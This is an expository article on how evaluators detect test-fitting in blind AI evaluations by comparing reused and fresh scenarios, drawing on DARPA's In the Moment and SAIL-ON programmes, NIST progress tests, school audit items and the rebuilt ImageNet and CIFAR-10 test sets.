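# Detecting test-fitting in blind AI evaluations by comparing reused and fresh scenarios

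## How blind evaluation rounds work and how teams come to fit the test

A blind evaluation tests an AI system on cases its developers have not seen. An independent evaluator prepares the cases, keeps them secret, runs each team's system on them and scores the answers. The cases are kept secret for the same reason as a school exam. A pupil who has read the paper beforehand can do well without knowing the subject, so the examiner learns little from the mark. Research funders use these evaluations to compare teams and decide whose work to keep paying for.

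A long programme usually tests its teams in a series of scheduled rounds. In each round, the evaluator runs and scores every team's system. The series often includes a rehearsal round, called a dry run. Teams unavoidably learn about the test by taking it. Leakage is any route by which information about test scenarios or their scoring reaches a team before the evaluator tests the team on them. The term is neutral and includes disclosures that the organisers intended. Test-fitting is tuning a system to properties of a particular test so that its score rises more than its ability. A team may do this deliberately or without noticing, and a team that receives a lot of leaked information may not do it at all.

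### The In the Moment programme

In the Moment (ITM) is a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced it as an effort to build and evaluate decision-making software for situations where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. The first case was medical triage in small military units, where a medic with too few supplies must decide whom to treat first. Because such decisions have no answer key, the programme scores alignment, meaning how closely the software's choices resemble those of a particular expert or group of experts. The idea comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in different places, so researchers count a computer-drawn edge as good when it falls within the spread of the experts' edges.

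DARPA divided the work among separate teams. Characterisation teams study human decision-makers, write scenarios and devise the alignment score. Developers build the algorithmic decision-makers. An evaluator designs and runs the rounds, and a policy group advises on law and ethics. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology as the characterisation teams, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research as the developers, and CACI as the evaluator. The call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), barred the evaluator from also holding a characterisation or development contract, so that it would have no system of its own in the rounds. This rule did not separate the characterisation teams, who write the scenarios, from the developers, and the plan required those two groups to collaborate.

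A scenario in this programme describes an environment and a situation, and includes one or more decision questions, which DARPA calls "probes". Most are forced choices among a few options. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), from Kitware, Raytheon BBN and Kairos Research, published 62 triage scenarios of this kind in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Each has some background, a question, and answers that the scenario's author labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. The credited answer depends on the target level. For example, one of the six attributes is "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients with more moral merit. Choosing the patient who got hurt while helping others earns credit if the target is high moral desert, but counts as an error if the target is low.

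DARPA planned for Phase 1 to last 24 months, with a metric refinement evaluation by month 12 (month 10 in a list of milestones in the same document), a dry run by month 16 and a final evaluation by month 19. The final evaluation was to inform a decision, at about month 21, on whether to continue each team's work. After every event, the evaluator had to deliver a detailed written report on the strengths and weaknesses of each approach, within 45 days according to the main text and 30 according to the table of deliverables. Developers would have had three months between the dry run and the final evaluation. If the evaluator shared the dry-run report with them, they would have had it for the last six weeks to two months of that period.

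Developers' algorithms also had to generalise to novel scenarios, including ones that the evaluator might write itself. The same demand was central to SAIL-ON, an earlier DARPA programme on how AI systems cope with novelty. DARPA suggested that the evaluator might check alignment on a hold-out set of questions it had kept from the developers. But it told the characterisation teams to use no more than hundreds of questions in total for a domain, because a method that required thousands would be useless to a busy expert in the field. Questions are therefore scarce, which gives the evaluator a reason to reuse some.

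In the central experiment of DARPA's programme, "blinded" means that triage professionals compare sets of decisions without knowing whether a person or a program made them. This protects the result against prejudice for or against machines, but that protection does not depend on hiding the scenarios from developers.

DARPA wrote this plan before it had chosen any teams, and the programme then held the three kinds of round in the planned order. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the rounds from the perspective of Soar Technology's characterisation team. In the metric refinement round, the team found that its practice of expressing each target as a single number squeezed alignment scores into a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions built to match the target ideally. It replaced the number with a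 probability distribution. The dry run had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses. It used about 12 questions for each of two attributes, a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to recover good function. Alignment did not significantly predict whether participants trusted a system. For the full evaluation, the researchers kept both attributes, cut each scenario to six questions and showed participants an injury-severity score. The AI systems had also been developed further. Alignment now predicted trust for the lives-saved attribute, but for the other attribute it did so only after the researchers rescored the data by a new method.

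This sequence shows how little we can infer from an improvement between rounds. The scenarios, scoring and systems all changed together, and the developers had already built systems for the same two attributes before the full evaluation. None of this is evidence of test-fitting, since the outcome was human participants' trust and the researchers had good reasons for their changes.

The later work moved further from the plan. Phase 2 was to deal with mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, which dates the start of the phase to April 2025, describes an extension to cybersecurity. Triage testing also continued. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the evaluation team, reports that 64 military medical participants preferred the aligned system to an unaligned baseline in 85 per cent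 of forced choices. Two of the study's four attributes were merit focus (whether the medic holds patients responsible for what happened) and affiliation focus (whether the medic favours members of the same unit). British trials in October 2025 also included both attributes, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. So a type of question can stay in use well after the round it was devised for. Published scenarios are reused even more widely. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* made its 62 scenarios public, and a year later *ALIGN* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing decision-making software, used the same dataset.

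### How information reaches a team

Some of the ways teams learn about the test are built into the programme. DARPA had the characterisation teams give developers a working copy of their scoring framework, and it suggested that developers explore how a set of questions maps onto the attributes and how that mapping affects the alignment score. It also planned a meeting of all the lead researchers every six months, with topic working groups as needed, and required every contract to include an information-sharing clause. A research programme could hardly work without such sharing. To keep a test blind, an evaluator therefore has to know what teams have already been told. Evaluators usually track this in an exposure record, which lists which team received what information about which scenarios, and when.

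A hypothetical developer's system has to read the dry-run scenarios to answer them. Unless the evaluator runs everything on sealed machines, the developer's logs will therefore contain the full text before the final evaluation. Even with sealed machines, the developer needs the input format to connect its system, and from the format it knows that a question presents two casualties, a few vital signs and five courses of action. It also knows the topic, because someone had to tell it which attributes to align to.

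The score report arrives some weeks later. If it gives a result for each question, the developer can work out which answers were credited. On a question with two options, a single "wrong" identifies the credited answer. With five options, it eliminates one, and another attempt may eliminate a second. A report that gives only totals reveals far less, although theorists have studied how much a patient team could extract even from those. If the evaluator also comments that the system gives up too early on badly wounded patients, the developer knows which way to adjust it.

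The developer then asks the evaluator whether the system has to handle casualties whose chance of survival is close to zero. To help prevent crashes during the evaluation, the evaluator replies that every casualty will have a chance between 20 and 90 per cent. This reveals the range of one of the parameters from which the evaluator generates scenarios. With the format, the credited answers and the range, the developer can write its own generator and produce thousands of practice scenarios that closely resemble the real ones, without having been given any scenario from the final evaluation.

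### Exact scenarios, scenario families and the scoring rule

A team can use such information to fit its system to the test more or less narrowly. The narrowest fit is to exact scenarios. Suppose a medic in a dry-run question has time to treat only one of two people, a sergeant with a chest wound and a 30 per cent chance of survival or a villager with a crushed leg and an 85 per cent chance. The target is an expert who tries to save as many lives as possible, so the credited choice is the villager. A system trained on the dry-run logs may learn only to pick the villager when these two people appear. If the evaluator then swaps the two survival figures, the credited choice becomes the sergeant, but the system still picks the villager.

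A team can also fit its system to a scenario family, which is the set of all scenarios that one template or generator can produce by varying its parameters. For example, a template might always present two casualties, state a survival chance for each, and let the medic treat one. A system that picks the larger number will earn full credit on every scenario in the family, including those no one has generated yet. A scenario with a different structure might have one casualty with a 90 per cent chance of surviving if treated and two others with 70 per cent each, where the medic can treat both of the others in the time the first would take. If no one survives untreated, treating the pair saves 1.4 lives on average and treating the single casualty saves 0.9. The system would still pick the single casualty, because 90 is the largest number.

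Fitting to the scoring rule is harder to picture, and ITM's way of scoring gives a useful illustration. Cohn and colleagues represented a person's tendency on each attribute as a distribution over many answers, and they compared it with the system's distribution by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

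where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is zero exactly when P and Q are the same. Take a much simplified version with 12 triage questions, each offering one answer that saves the most lives and one that does not. The expert gives the life-saving answer nine times and makes three exceptions. A system that gives the life-saving answer on any nine questions has the same distribution as the expert, and hence a perfect score. Yet if it makes its own three exceptions in the wrong places, it disagrees with the expert on six questions out of 12. A developer who knew the rule could reach that score by getting the proportions right and ignoring the patients.

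New scenarios from the old template will expose a system that has memorised particular cases, but not the system that picks the larger number, because its shortcut works on them too. A system that exploits the scoring rule will do well on any scenarios as long as the rule stays the same.

### Fitting without cheating

Not every case of test-fitting is misconduct. Dry runs exist so that teams can find and fix problems. If a team learns from a dry run that its system neglects internal bleeding, and corrects this properly, the system's score and ability both rise and there is no test-fitting. Other fixes are harder to classify. A system that misreads the evaluator's file format will score badly however good its triage is, and correcting the error raises its score without raising its ability. This technically meets the definition of test-fitting, but it is harmless because the earlier score was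 too low.

When teams fit the test without cheating, the most common reason is probably that they chose the instructions that scored best on it. Small changes in how a developer instructs a language model can have large effects. Hu and colleagues gave one model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a written description of the attribute it should express and combined its answers over repeated samples. Without any retraining, its accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to 83 per cent on high targets and 86 per cent on low ones. Any sensible developer will therefore try several wordings. Suppose a developer tests three wordings on the same 12 dry-run questions and keeps the best, and each would get 60 per cent of questions right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the three will score about 72 per cent on average, by luck. On new questions of the same difficulty, it will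 fall back to 60 per cent, but the developer may sincerely believe that the system has improved by 12 points.

An evaluator cannot reliably tell from the scores whether a team intended to fit the test, so it does better to look for the fitting itself. There are three main ways to do this. The first is to run each system on reused scenarios, which have appeared in an earlier round or dry run, and on fresh scenarios, which are made for the current round and unknown to every team. The evaluator then computes the gap, which is the mean score on the reused scenarios minus the mean score on the fresh ones. The second is to alter a scenario's parameters slightly and see whether the system's decision changes when, and only when, it should. The third is to check for hard-coded responses, which are outputs a system produces because it has recognised a test scenario or its surface features, regardless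 of the facts that should decide the case.

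## Choosing which scenarios to reuse and which to make fresh

An evaluator has to plan the comparison of reused and fresh scenarios before the dry run. If it uses all its scenarios in the dry run, it will have to write the fresh ones months later, perhaps with different authors, and a difference in scores may then come from the writing rather than from test-fitting. It also has to decide how much the fresh scenarios should differ from the old ones, since a team's shortcut may still work if the changes are small.

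### Grades of freshness

The least fresh scenario is an exact repeat. A high score on repeats is hard to interpret because it can come from skill or memory, but the evaluator needs repeats as a baseline. A scenario from the same family with new parameters, such as different injuries and survival chances, is fresher. The freshest kind comes from a new family that tests the same skill, like the scenario in which a medic can treat two people in the time one would take.

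The evaluator learns most from how scores change between these grades. A drop in score from exact repeats to new parameters suggests that a team fitted its system to the exact scenarios. A further drop from new parameters to a new family suggests that the system uses a shortcut that works across the old family, such as picking the larger number, although the new family may simply be harder. To catch a system that exploits the scoring rule, the evaluator has to score the same answers a second way, for example by counting the choices that match the expert's.

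Finer grades of freshness can help show what a system is reacting to. Hume AI, a voice software company, looked at a recording of a parliamentary speech whose official transcript wrongly omits the words "thank you Mr President". Six of eleven speech-recognition models also left the words out when transcribing the original recording. Five still omitted them with a synthetic clone of the same speaker's voice, one with a fresher parliamentary clone, and none with a generic synthetic voice. Only one of the six models seems to have depended on the exact recording. The others were probably responding to the sound of the speaker or the chamber, and an evaluator who had tried only the same-speaker clone would have thought their behaviour had nothing to do with the test. This example tests only one sentence, but the method would suit scenarios equally well.

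### Audit items inside a school test

School testing has the most developed theory of how to mix familiar and unfamiliar questions. Because American schools are judged by their pupils' scores, some teachers prepare pupils for the test at the expense of the subject. Researchers call the result score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the improvement in mastery warrants. They have usually looked for it by comparing the trend on the high-stakes test with the trend on a separate test that has no consequences. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) point out that the usual American comparison test covers only three grades, does not run every year and uses a different scale, and that pupils may try less hard on it because it does not count. They propose building the check into the high-stakes test itself, as a block of audit items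 that avoid the test's predictable features.

Their theory treats a test score ζ as a function of many elements of performance, π₁, π₂ and so on. These include knowledge of the subject but also such things as skill with a particular question format. The effective test weight of element *i* is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to whatever the score should measure. No one can usually put a number on the inference weight, but trouble starts where the two weights differ. Teachers can neglect an element that matters but has no test weight, and the score will not suffer. They can also drill an element that has test weight but does not matter, and the score will rise.

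Koretz and Béguin have an audit item for each case. A content audit item covers important material that the regular questions leave out. A style audit item covers the same material as the regular questions but presents it differently. In their example of a weakness in style, questions on Pythagoras's theorem in the Massachusetts test for tenth-graders generally have whole-number answers, so a guide to the test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has learned these ratios can work out that a triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a long side of 10 without knowing the theorem. A style audit item could give short sides of 4 and 6, where neither ratio helps because the long side is √52, or about 7.2. The arithmetic is also harder, so some pupils who know the theorem will lose marks too.

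If every dry-run casualty in a triage programme was an adult with a wound, a content audit might add children or burns. A style audit might keep the casualties and the decision that earns credit but put the vital signs in a table instead of a paragraph. To find features worth auditing, Koretz and Béguin recommend comparing several past versions of a test, reading its scoring guides and looking at commercial preparation books. Evaluators of AI systems can examine their own templates in the same way, along with whatever the teams disclose about their prompts and practice data.

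The evaluator must also write down beforehand which skill it means to test. A developer may object that its system did badly on the fresh scenarios only because their format had changed. Koretz and Béguin discuss an official panel that defended state tests in a similar way, accepting differences in format as an innocent reason for two tests to disagree. They reply that format is usually irrelevant to what a score should measure, so a score that depends on it is misleading. This answers the developer's objection only if the format was not part of the announced task. Similarly, a poor result on burns counts against a triage system if the announced task was triage in general, but not if it was only the treatment of wounds.

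### When to introduce the audit items

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test. Two introduce all of them at the start, one introduces some at the start and some later, and two introduce them only later.

| Design | When audit items enter | How they get onto a common scale | Equivalent in an AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, static (IIS) | First year, then the same items every year | All items run together before anyone can prepare | Run one audit family in the dry run and in every later round |
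| Initial, dynamic (IID) | Several blocks in the first year, then one block a year in rotation | As above | Run three audit families in the dry run and bring back one per round |
| Combined (IPIN) | One block in the first year, another about two years later | The early block links the later one to the original scale | Keep an audit family from the dry run and add one aimed at shortcuts seen since |
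| Later, internal link only (PIN) | For example, the third year | No common scale with the first years | Add a new family in the third round and compare teams with different exposure |
| Later, external link (PIEC) | Any year after the first | Pupils elsewhere, who do not face the important test, take both kinds of item | Run both sets on reference systems, which are frozen and unexposed to either |

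Running an audit family from the dry run onward lets the evaluator measure how its gap with the regular scenarios changes. Suppose that in the third round the teams average 80 per cent on the regular scenarios and 65 per cent on the audit family. If the averages in the dry run were 60 and 55, then 5 of the 15 points were there from the beginning and 10 have appeared since. If the audit family is new in the third round, the evaluator can't tell how much of the 15-point gap exists because the audit family is harder.

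Standard statistical methods do not solve this problem, and can hide it. Testing agencies put items on a common scale with a model in which the chance of a correct answer is

P = γ + (1 − γ) · exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the pupil's proficiency, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates strong pupils from weak ones, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly. Proficiency and difficulty affect the answer only through the difference θ − β, so an agency compares years by repeating some linking items and assuming that their β has not changed. Suppose coaching makes the linking items easier by *c* while real proficiency stays at θ. The agency, holding β fixed, will estimate proficiency as θ + *c*. If it then adds an audit item of true difficulty *b*, pupils will perform on it according to θ − *b*. Because the agency believes their proficiency is θ + *c*,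 it will estimate the item's difficulty as *b* + *c* and will not detect the inflation.

Early audit items have a different weakness. They can miss serious inflation, because many of the features that teachers exploit arise by accident and become visible only after several versions of a test. Even then, no one knows in advance which ones teachers will use. Anyone studying the first test will also see the audit items, so they will no longer be a surprise. Koretz and Béguin suggest giving the audit items to only a sample of pupils in the first year. An AI evaluator might run them on its own sealed machines and leave them out of the dry-run report. Koretz and Béguin think the static design suits test-makers who already know what they are leaving out. For example, a triage evaluator that has decided to use only two-casualty templates can prepare a three-casualty family from the start.

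Test designers can aim late items at known patterns and use them to compare schools even without a common scale. Koretz and Béguin cite a 1998 study of Kentucky's tests, which reused some questions. If preparation for the old questions was producing the gains, new questions should have been relatively harder in the schools whose scores had risen most. The researchers found no such relationship in reading, but a modest one in three of four comparisons in mathematics. Koretz and Béguin suspect that the study underestimated the effect because its new questions resembled the old ones. In an AI programme, the evaluator could compare a team that received the full dry-run report with one that joined afterwards. A harder audit family should lower both teams' scores, so a larger gap for the team that had the report would be some evidence of test-fitting. But In the Moment began with two developers,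 far fewer than the number of schools in Kentucky, and two teams differ in many ways besides what they know about the test.

The combined design seems best for most programmes, because its early block provides the scale and its later block can follow what teams actually do. Unlike schools, AI evaluators can also store a copy of each team's system from the first round and run it on audit items written years later.

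### SAIL-ON's hidden generator

Koretz and Béguin considered making an entire test unpredictable, but judged that this would require too many new questions and make results hard to compare across years. A computer game reduces the first problem because software can generate new situations easily. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used Monopoly in this way. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the simulator, GNOME. A developer's agent plays a series of games against three opponents with fixed strategies. Partway through, at a point the developer does not know, the evaluator changes something about the game and keeps the change until the end of the series. The evaluator then compares the agent's win rate before and after the change.

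The programme calls such a change a novelty. One example gives Boardwalk, one of the two most expensive properties, a colour of its own. A player normally has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them, so the owner of Boardwalk can now build at once. If the evaluator instead gives both expensive properties the same new colour, the board looks just as different but hardly anything changes in play. Another novelty raises the number of dice from two to three, four or five, and the evaluator can draw a new number for each game, which gives new parameters within one family.

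GNOME has a public novelty generator, with examples that teams can practise on, and a secret one that the evaluator uses for evaluations. The evaluations draw on a library of about 45 to 50 novelties of several categories and difficulty levels. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in one of these evaluations, and confirms that the evaluator did not tell the agent's developers the set of possible novelties.

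A hidden generator keeps the exact test cases secret, but a team can still fit its agent to the families of novelty that the hidden and public generators share. The public demonstration of GNOME included extra dice, and the agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built tracks how many dice there are, how many sides they have and how often each number comes up. This is sensible engineering, and it will help with any dice novelty from either generator, but not with a new kind of building. In the evaluation, the agent correctly detected 90 per cent of easy attribute novelties, such as changed rents, but only 40 per cent of easy class novelties, which introduce new kinds of object. The best competing results were 80 and 20 per cent, so the gap probably arose because class novelties were harder to notice, rather than because the team had prepared more for attribute novelties.

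Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that an evaluation like this always needs some good faith. They expect teams not to use syntactic or other cues to detect a novelty or play around it. An agent may rely only on its existing model of the game and what it can observe during play. Scores alone would not show whether a team had followed this rule, because an agent that spots an unfamiliar label in the game's data will appear to detect the novelty just as well as one that notices the dice behaving strangely.

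The evaluator also periodically released small sets of the novelties it had used, so that teams could improve their agents before the next evaluation on the unreleased ones. An evaluator can easily turn a partial release like this into an experiment. Suppose it runs all 50 novelties in a library, releases 10 at random and then runs all 50 again. An agent that handled half of each group before the release now handles 80 per cent of the released novelties and 60 per cent of the others. The 10-point gain on the unreleased novelties looks like improvement that carries over to cases the team has not studied, while the additional 20 points on the released ones came from studying them.

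This comparison would have required SAIL-ON to rerun the released novelties alongside the unreleased ones. But the 40 unreleased novelties in the example still aren't fresh, because the agents have already played them and the developers may have kept logs. To find out whether developers learned anything from those logs, an evaluator also needs a group of novelties it has never run.

### NIST's progress tests

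The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did the opposite and kept one set of test material unchanged for years. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) describes an early case from EARS, a DARPA programme on transcribing speech. The programme had a "current" test set, which was new each year and which teams could afterwards use for development. It also had a fixed "progress" set, made up of broadcasts from February 2001 and a collection of telephone conversations. Only teams in the programme could run the progress set, and they received neither the correct transcripts nor detailed results. Secrecy mattered because DARPA used results on this set to decide whether to continue. On the broadcasts, the share of words that the best system got wrong had to fall from a baseline of 18.0 per cent to 14.4 per cent in the 2003 round and 6.0 per cent in the 2005 round. The best result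 in 2003 was 12.3 per cent.

The *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* (2004) required each team in the programme to run the same system on the new set and the progress set. Without that rule, a team could have tuned one system to the old recordings and entered another for the new ones, making a comparison of the two scores meaningless.

In 2008 NIST added progress tests to its machine translation evaluations. For both Arabic and Chinese, NIST (2008) planned a current set and a progress set of equal size, each with about 20,000 words of news and 15,000 words of web text. Participants received the reference translations for the current set after the round, but they had to delete the progress set's source text, their own translations of it and anything derived from either. NIST mainly invited teams that had completed earlier evaluations, and it barred everyone from training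 on text from July 2007 or later. In its official results, NIST (2008) describes the progress set as a blind benchmark for several evaluations and dates the material in both sets to July 2007.

NIST reused the same progress set in 2008 and 2009 to measure improvement without the differences in difficulty that come with every new test. NIST (2009) reported ten comparisons of a team's scores from the two years, and the score rose in nine. For example, BBN's score on Arabic rose from 0.419 to 0.438 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 1. NIST had changed its scoring program between the two years, so it scored both sets of translations with the new version. These rises are better evidence of improvement than rises on a published test would be. They still depend on trusting the teams, because NIST emailed them the text and could not check whether they deleted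 it.

NIST's published scores allow a rough comparison of old and new material, although it did not design the progress sets to detect test-fitting. The five teams with 2009 scores for both Arabic sets all did better on the new set, by about 0.03 to 0.08. This does not rule out fitting to the old set, because the new text may have been easier. It also came from a different month, June 2007, according to the *OpenMT09 EvalPlan*. Participants in another research programme, GALE, had previously had access to the new test data, so NIST (2009) listed them separately. An evaluator therefore needs an exposure record for its fresh scenarios as well as its reused ones.

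NIST (2012) planned to run the progress sets unchanged a third time and then release them. It also made partly fresh material from them by having human translators turn some of the English reference translations back into Arabic and Chinese, which gave new source sentences with old content. A system that had memorised the original Arabic would gain little from these sentences, but one that had learned the English reference translations might still do well. The progress sets appeared in a public catalogue the following year, where NIST (2013) states that the data had remained unseen between evaluations.

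Evaluators can also give feedback on only part of a test. In its *OpenMT Challenge 2015*, NIST let participants submit up to five times a day for six months, but showed them their scores on only 40 per cent of the test set. A team that tuned to those scores would probably improve more on that part than on the other 60 per cent. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* describes a current version of this idea, a ranking of speech-recognition models that uses private datasets alongside public ones.

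### A sample allocation for one round

For example, a triage programme might have a dry run, a final evaluation and at least one later round. Before the dry run, the evaluator writes ten scenario families, each with six easy, six medium and six hard scenarios. The evaluator draws lots to pick six families for the dry run, two that will first appear in the final evaluation and two for later rounds.

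It then divides the scenarios within each dry-run family. It shuffles the six easy ones and assigns two to the dry run, two to the final evaluation and two to later rounds, and does the same with the medium and hard ones. The dry run thus has 36 scenarios, in 18 pairs of the same family and difficulty. After the dry run, the evaluator tosses a coin for each pair. The teams receive the text and credited answer of one scenario and nothing about the other. Finally, the evaluator looks for shortcuts in the teams' dry-run answers and writes one more family of 18 scenarios to catch them. The final evaluation then looks like this:

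| Scenarios | Number | What teams may know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-run scenarios, disclosed | 18 | Full text and credited answers |
| Dry-run scenarios, not disclosed | 18 | Whatever their systems logged |
| New parameters in the dry-run families | 36 | The template |
| New families written at the start | 36 | The skill |
| New family written after the dry run | 18 | The skill |

That makes 126 scenarios, with another 72 kept back for later rounds. The 72 scenarios in the third and fourth rows were written before the dry run, but they count as fresh because the evaluator reserved them for this round and no team has encountered them. A system that does better on the disclosed dry-run scenarios than on the undisclosed dry-run scenarios has probably benefited from the disclosure. If it also does better on the undisclosed dry-run scenarios than on scenarios with new parameters, the team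 may have learned from its logs.

Random assignment makes these comparisons fair. An evaluator who chooses which scenarios to disclose will tend to pick the clearest ones. Kejriwal and Thomas picked novelties for their public demonstration partly because they were intuitive, which was reasonable for a demonstration but would bias a test for fitting. The bias can be large. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 94 per cent of games with medium attribute novelties and 29 per cent with hard class novelties. If the evaluator had released the medium attribute novelties and hidden the hard class ones, the agent would have shown a gap of 65 points without any fitting.

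Drawing lots within each level of difficulty, as in the sample allocation, prevents this kind of imbalance as long as the evaluator's difficulty labels are roughly right. The SAIL-ON programme had suitable categories. It sorted novelties into eight levels, from changes in objects to changes in goals and events, and graded them as easy, medium or hard (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*).

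Drawing lots works less well for whole families of scenarios. With only two new families in the round, both may happen to be hard, however carefully the evaluator drew them. The family written after the dry run was not chosen by lot. It has the best chance of exposing a shortcut, but a low score on it is the hardest to interpret, and the evaluator will need reference systems to judge its difficulty.

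Each team should submit one frozen system for all 126 scenarios. The evaluator should present the scenarios in random order and in the same layout, so that nothing marks them as old or new. In a group of 18, each scenario accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the score, so the smaller groups can reveal only large effects. A programme that needs to detect smaller effects should use more scenarios per group, which means more work for the experts who supply the credited answers.

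The 72 scenarios kept back are likely to cause arguments, since they cost money and produce no results this year. Koretz and Béguin foresaw a related difficulty with audit items in schools, where everyone wants scores to rise and audit items can, in the medium term, only leave the gains unchanged or reduce them. They concluded that using such items would take a change of policy or an independent party with no stake in higher scores. An AI programme with a separate evaluator already has the independent party, but the contract should also give the evaluator the right to withhold scenarios from the teams and the programme's own managers.

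## Making sure the two sets are equally hard

A team that scores 78 per cent on reused scenarios and 66 per cent on fresh ones has a gap of 12 points. Test-fitting could produce that gap, but so could a fresh set that is simply harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between two test scores into three parts. They worked with error rates, but the same split applies to scores. If S is the reused set, S′ the fresh set, and D and D′ the processes that produced them, then

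A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)],

where A(D) is the score a system would get on an unlimited supply of scenarios from D. The first part is the adaptivity gap, which grows when a team fits its system to the particular scenarios in S. The second is the distribution gap, the systematic difference between the two processes. The third is the luck of which fresh scenarios the evaluator happened to draw.

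One system's two scores give only the total. Even the split doesn't always separate test-fitting from difficulty. If a team has fitted its system to a whole scenario family, the system will do well on everything from D, so the second part will include the effect of the fitting as well as the effect of difficulty.

### Random assignment, matching and human solve rates

The surest remedy is to write one pool of scenarios and randomly assign each one to the dry run or the fresh set, as in the sample allocation above. D and D′ are then the same process, so the second part of the gap is zero. Recht and colleagues point out that benchmark makers could do this by splitting a large collection in two and hiding one half for several years, but they knew of no such hidden half for the tests they wanted to check. Many evaluators also lack one, because they inherited an old test or need new scenarios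 that target shortcuts nobody foresaw.

Evaluators can instead match the two sets on features that affect difficulty. In triage, these might include the number of casualties, the length of the description and the difference between the casualties' chances of survival. If the reused questions offer a choice between casualties with 30 and 85 per cent chances of survival, and the fresh ones between casualties with 55 and 60 per cent, a lower score on the fresh questions would be expected even without test-fitting. However, evaluators can match only the features they have thought of.

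Human solve rates combine many features into one number. The evaluator gives both sets to people who have seen neither and compares how often they answer correctly. In a programme without an answer key, such as In the Moment, the evaluator can tell people which attribute to follow and count how many pick the credited answer. But people and machines do not always find the same things hard, and a solve rate based on a few people is noisy. Researchers ran into both problems when they rebuilt two famous image tests.

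### The rebuilt image test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. By 2018 researchers had been comparing image classifiers on them for almost a decade, commonly tuning their models' settings on the same test images. The usual suspicion was that some of the reported progress was test-fitting. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower on them. In 2019 they published results for a wider range of models and added ImageNet.

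The researchers repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original test images came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 pictures and select every one that showed, for example, a goldfish.

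At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. The researchers had mixed some original ImageNet pictures into the grids, so they could estimate the spread of selection frequencies for each class in the original test and choose new pictures to match. The final set had 10,000 pictures, ten for each class.

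Every classifier did worse on the new images. These are some of the results:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
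| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When ImageNet answers counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the leading model fell from 96 to 90 per cent, equivalent to losing about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain these drops, because the 95 per cent margin of error with 10,000 images is at most one point either way.

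Anyone who saw only the drops might have concluded that the whole field had fitted its models to the test. The rankings suggest otherwise. Later models were the product of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning explained the drops, later models should have fallen furthest and progress on the new images should have levelled off. In fact the most accurate models generally fell least. In percentages, the researchers' best-fitting lines were

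CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Models that scored one point higher on the original ImageNet test scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely cause of the lower scores. They could not rule it out entirely, because tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount would also have left the rankings unchanged. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that models make similar mistakes, which may be why reusing the test did no clear damage.

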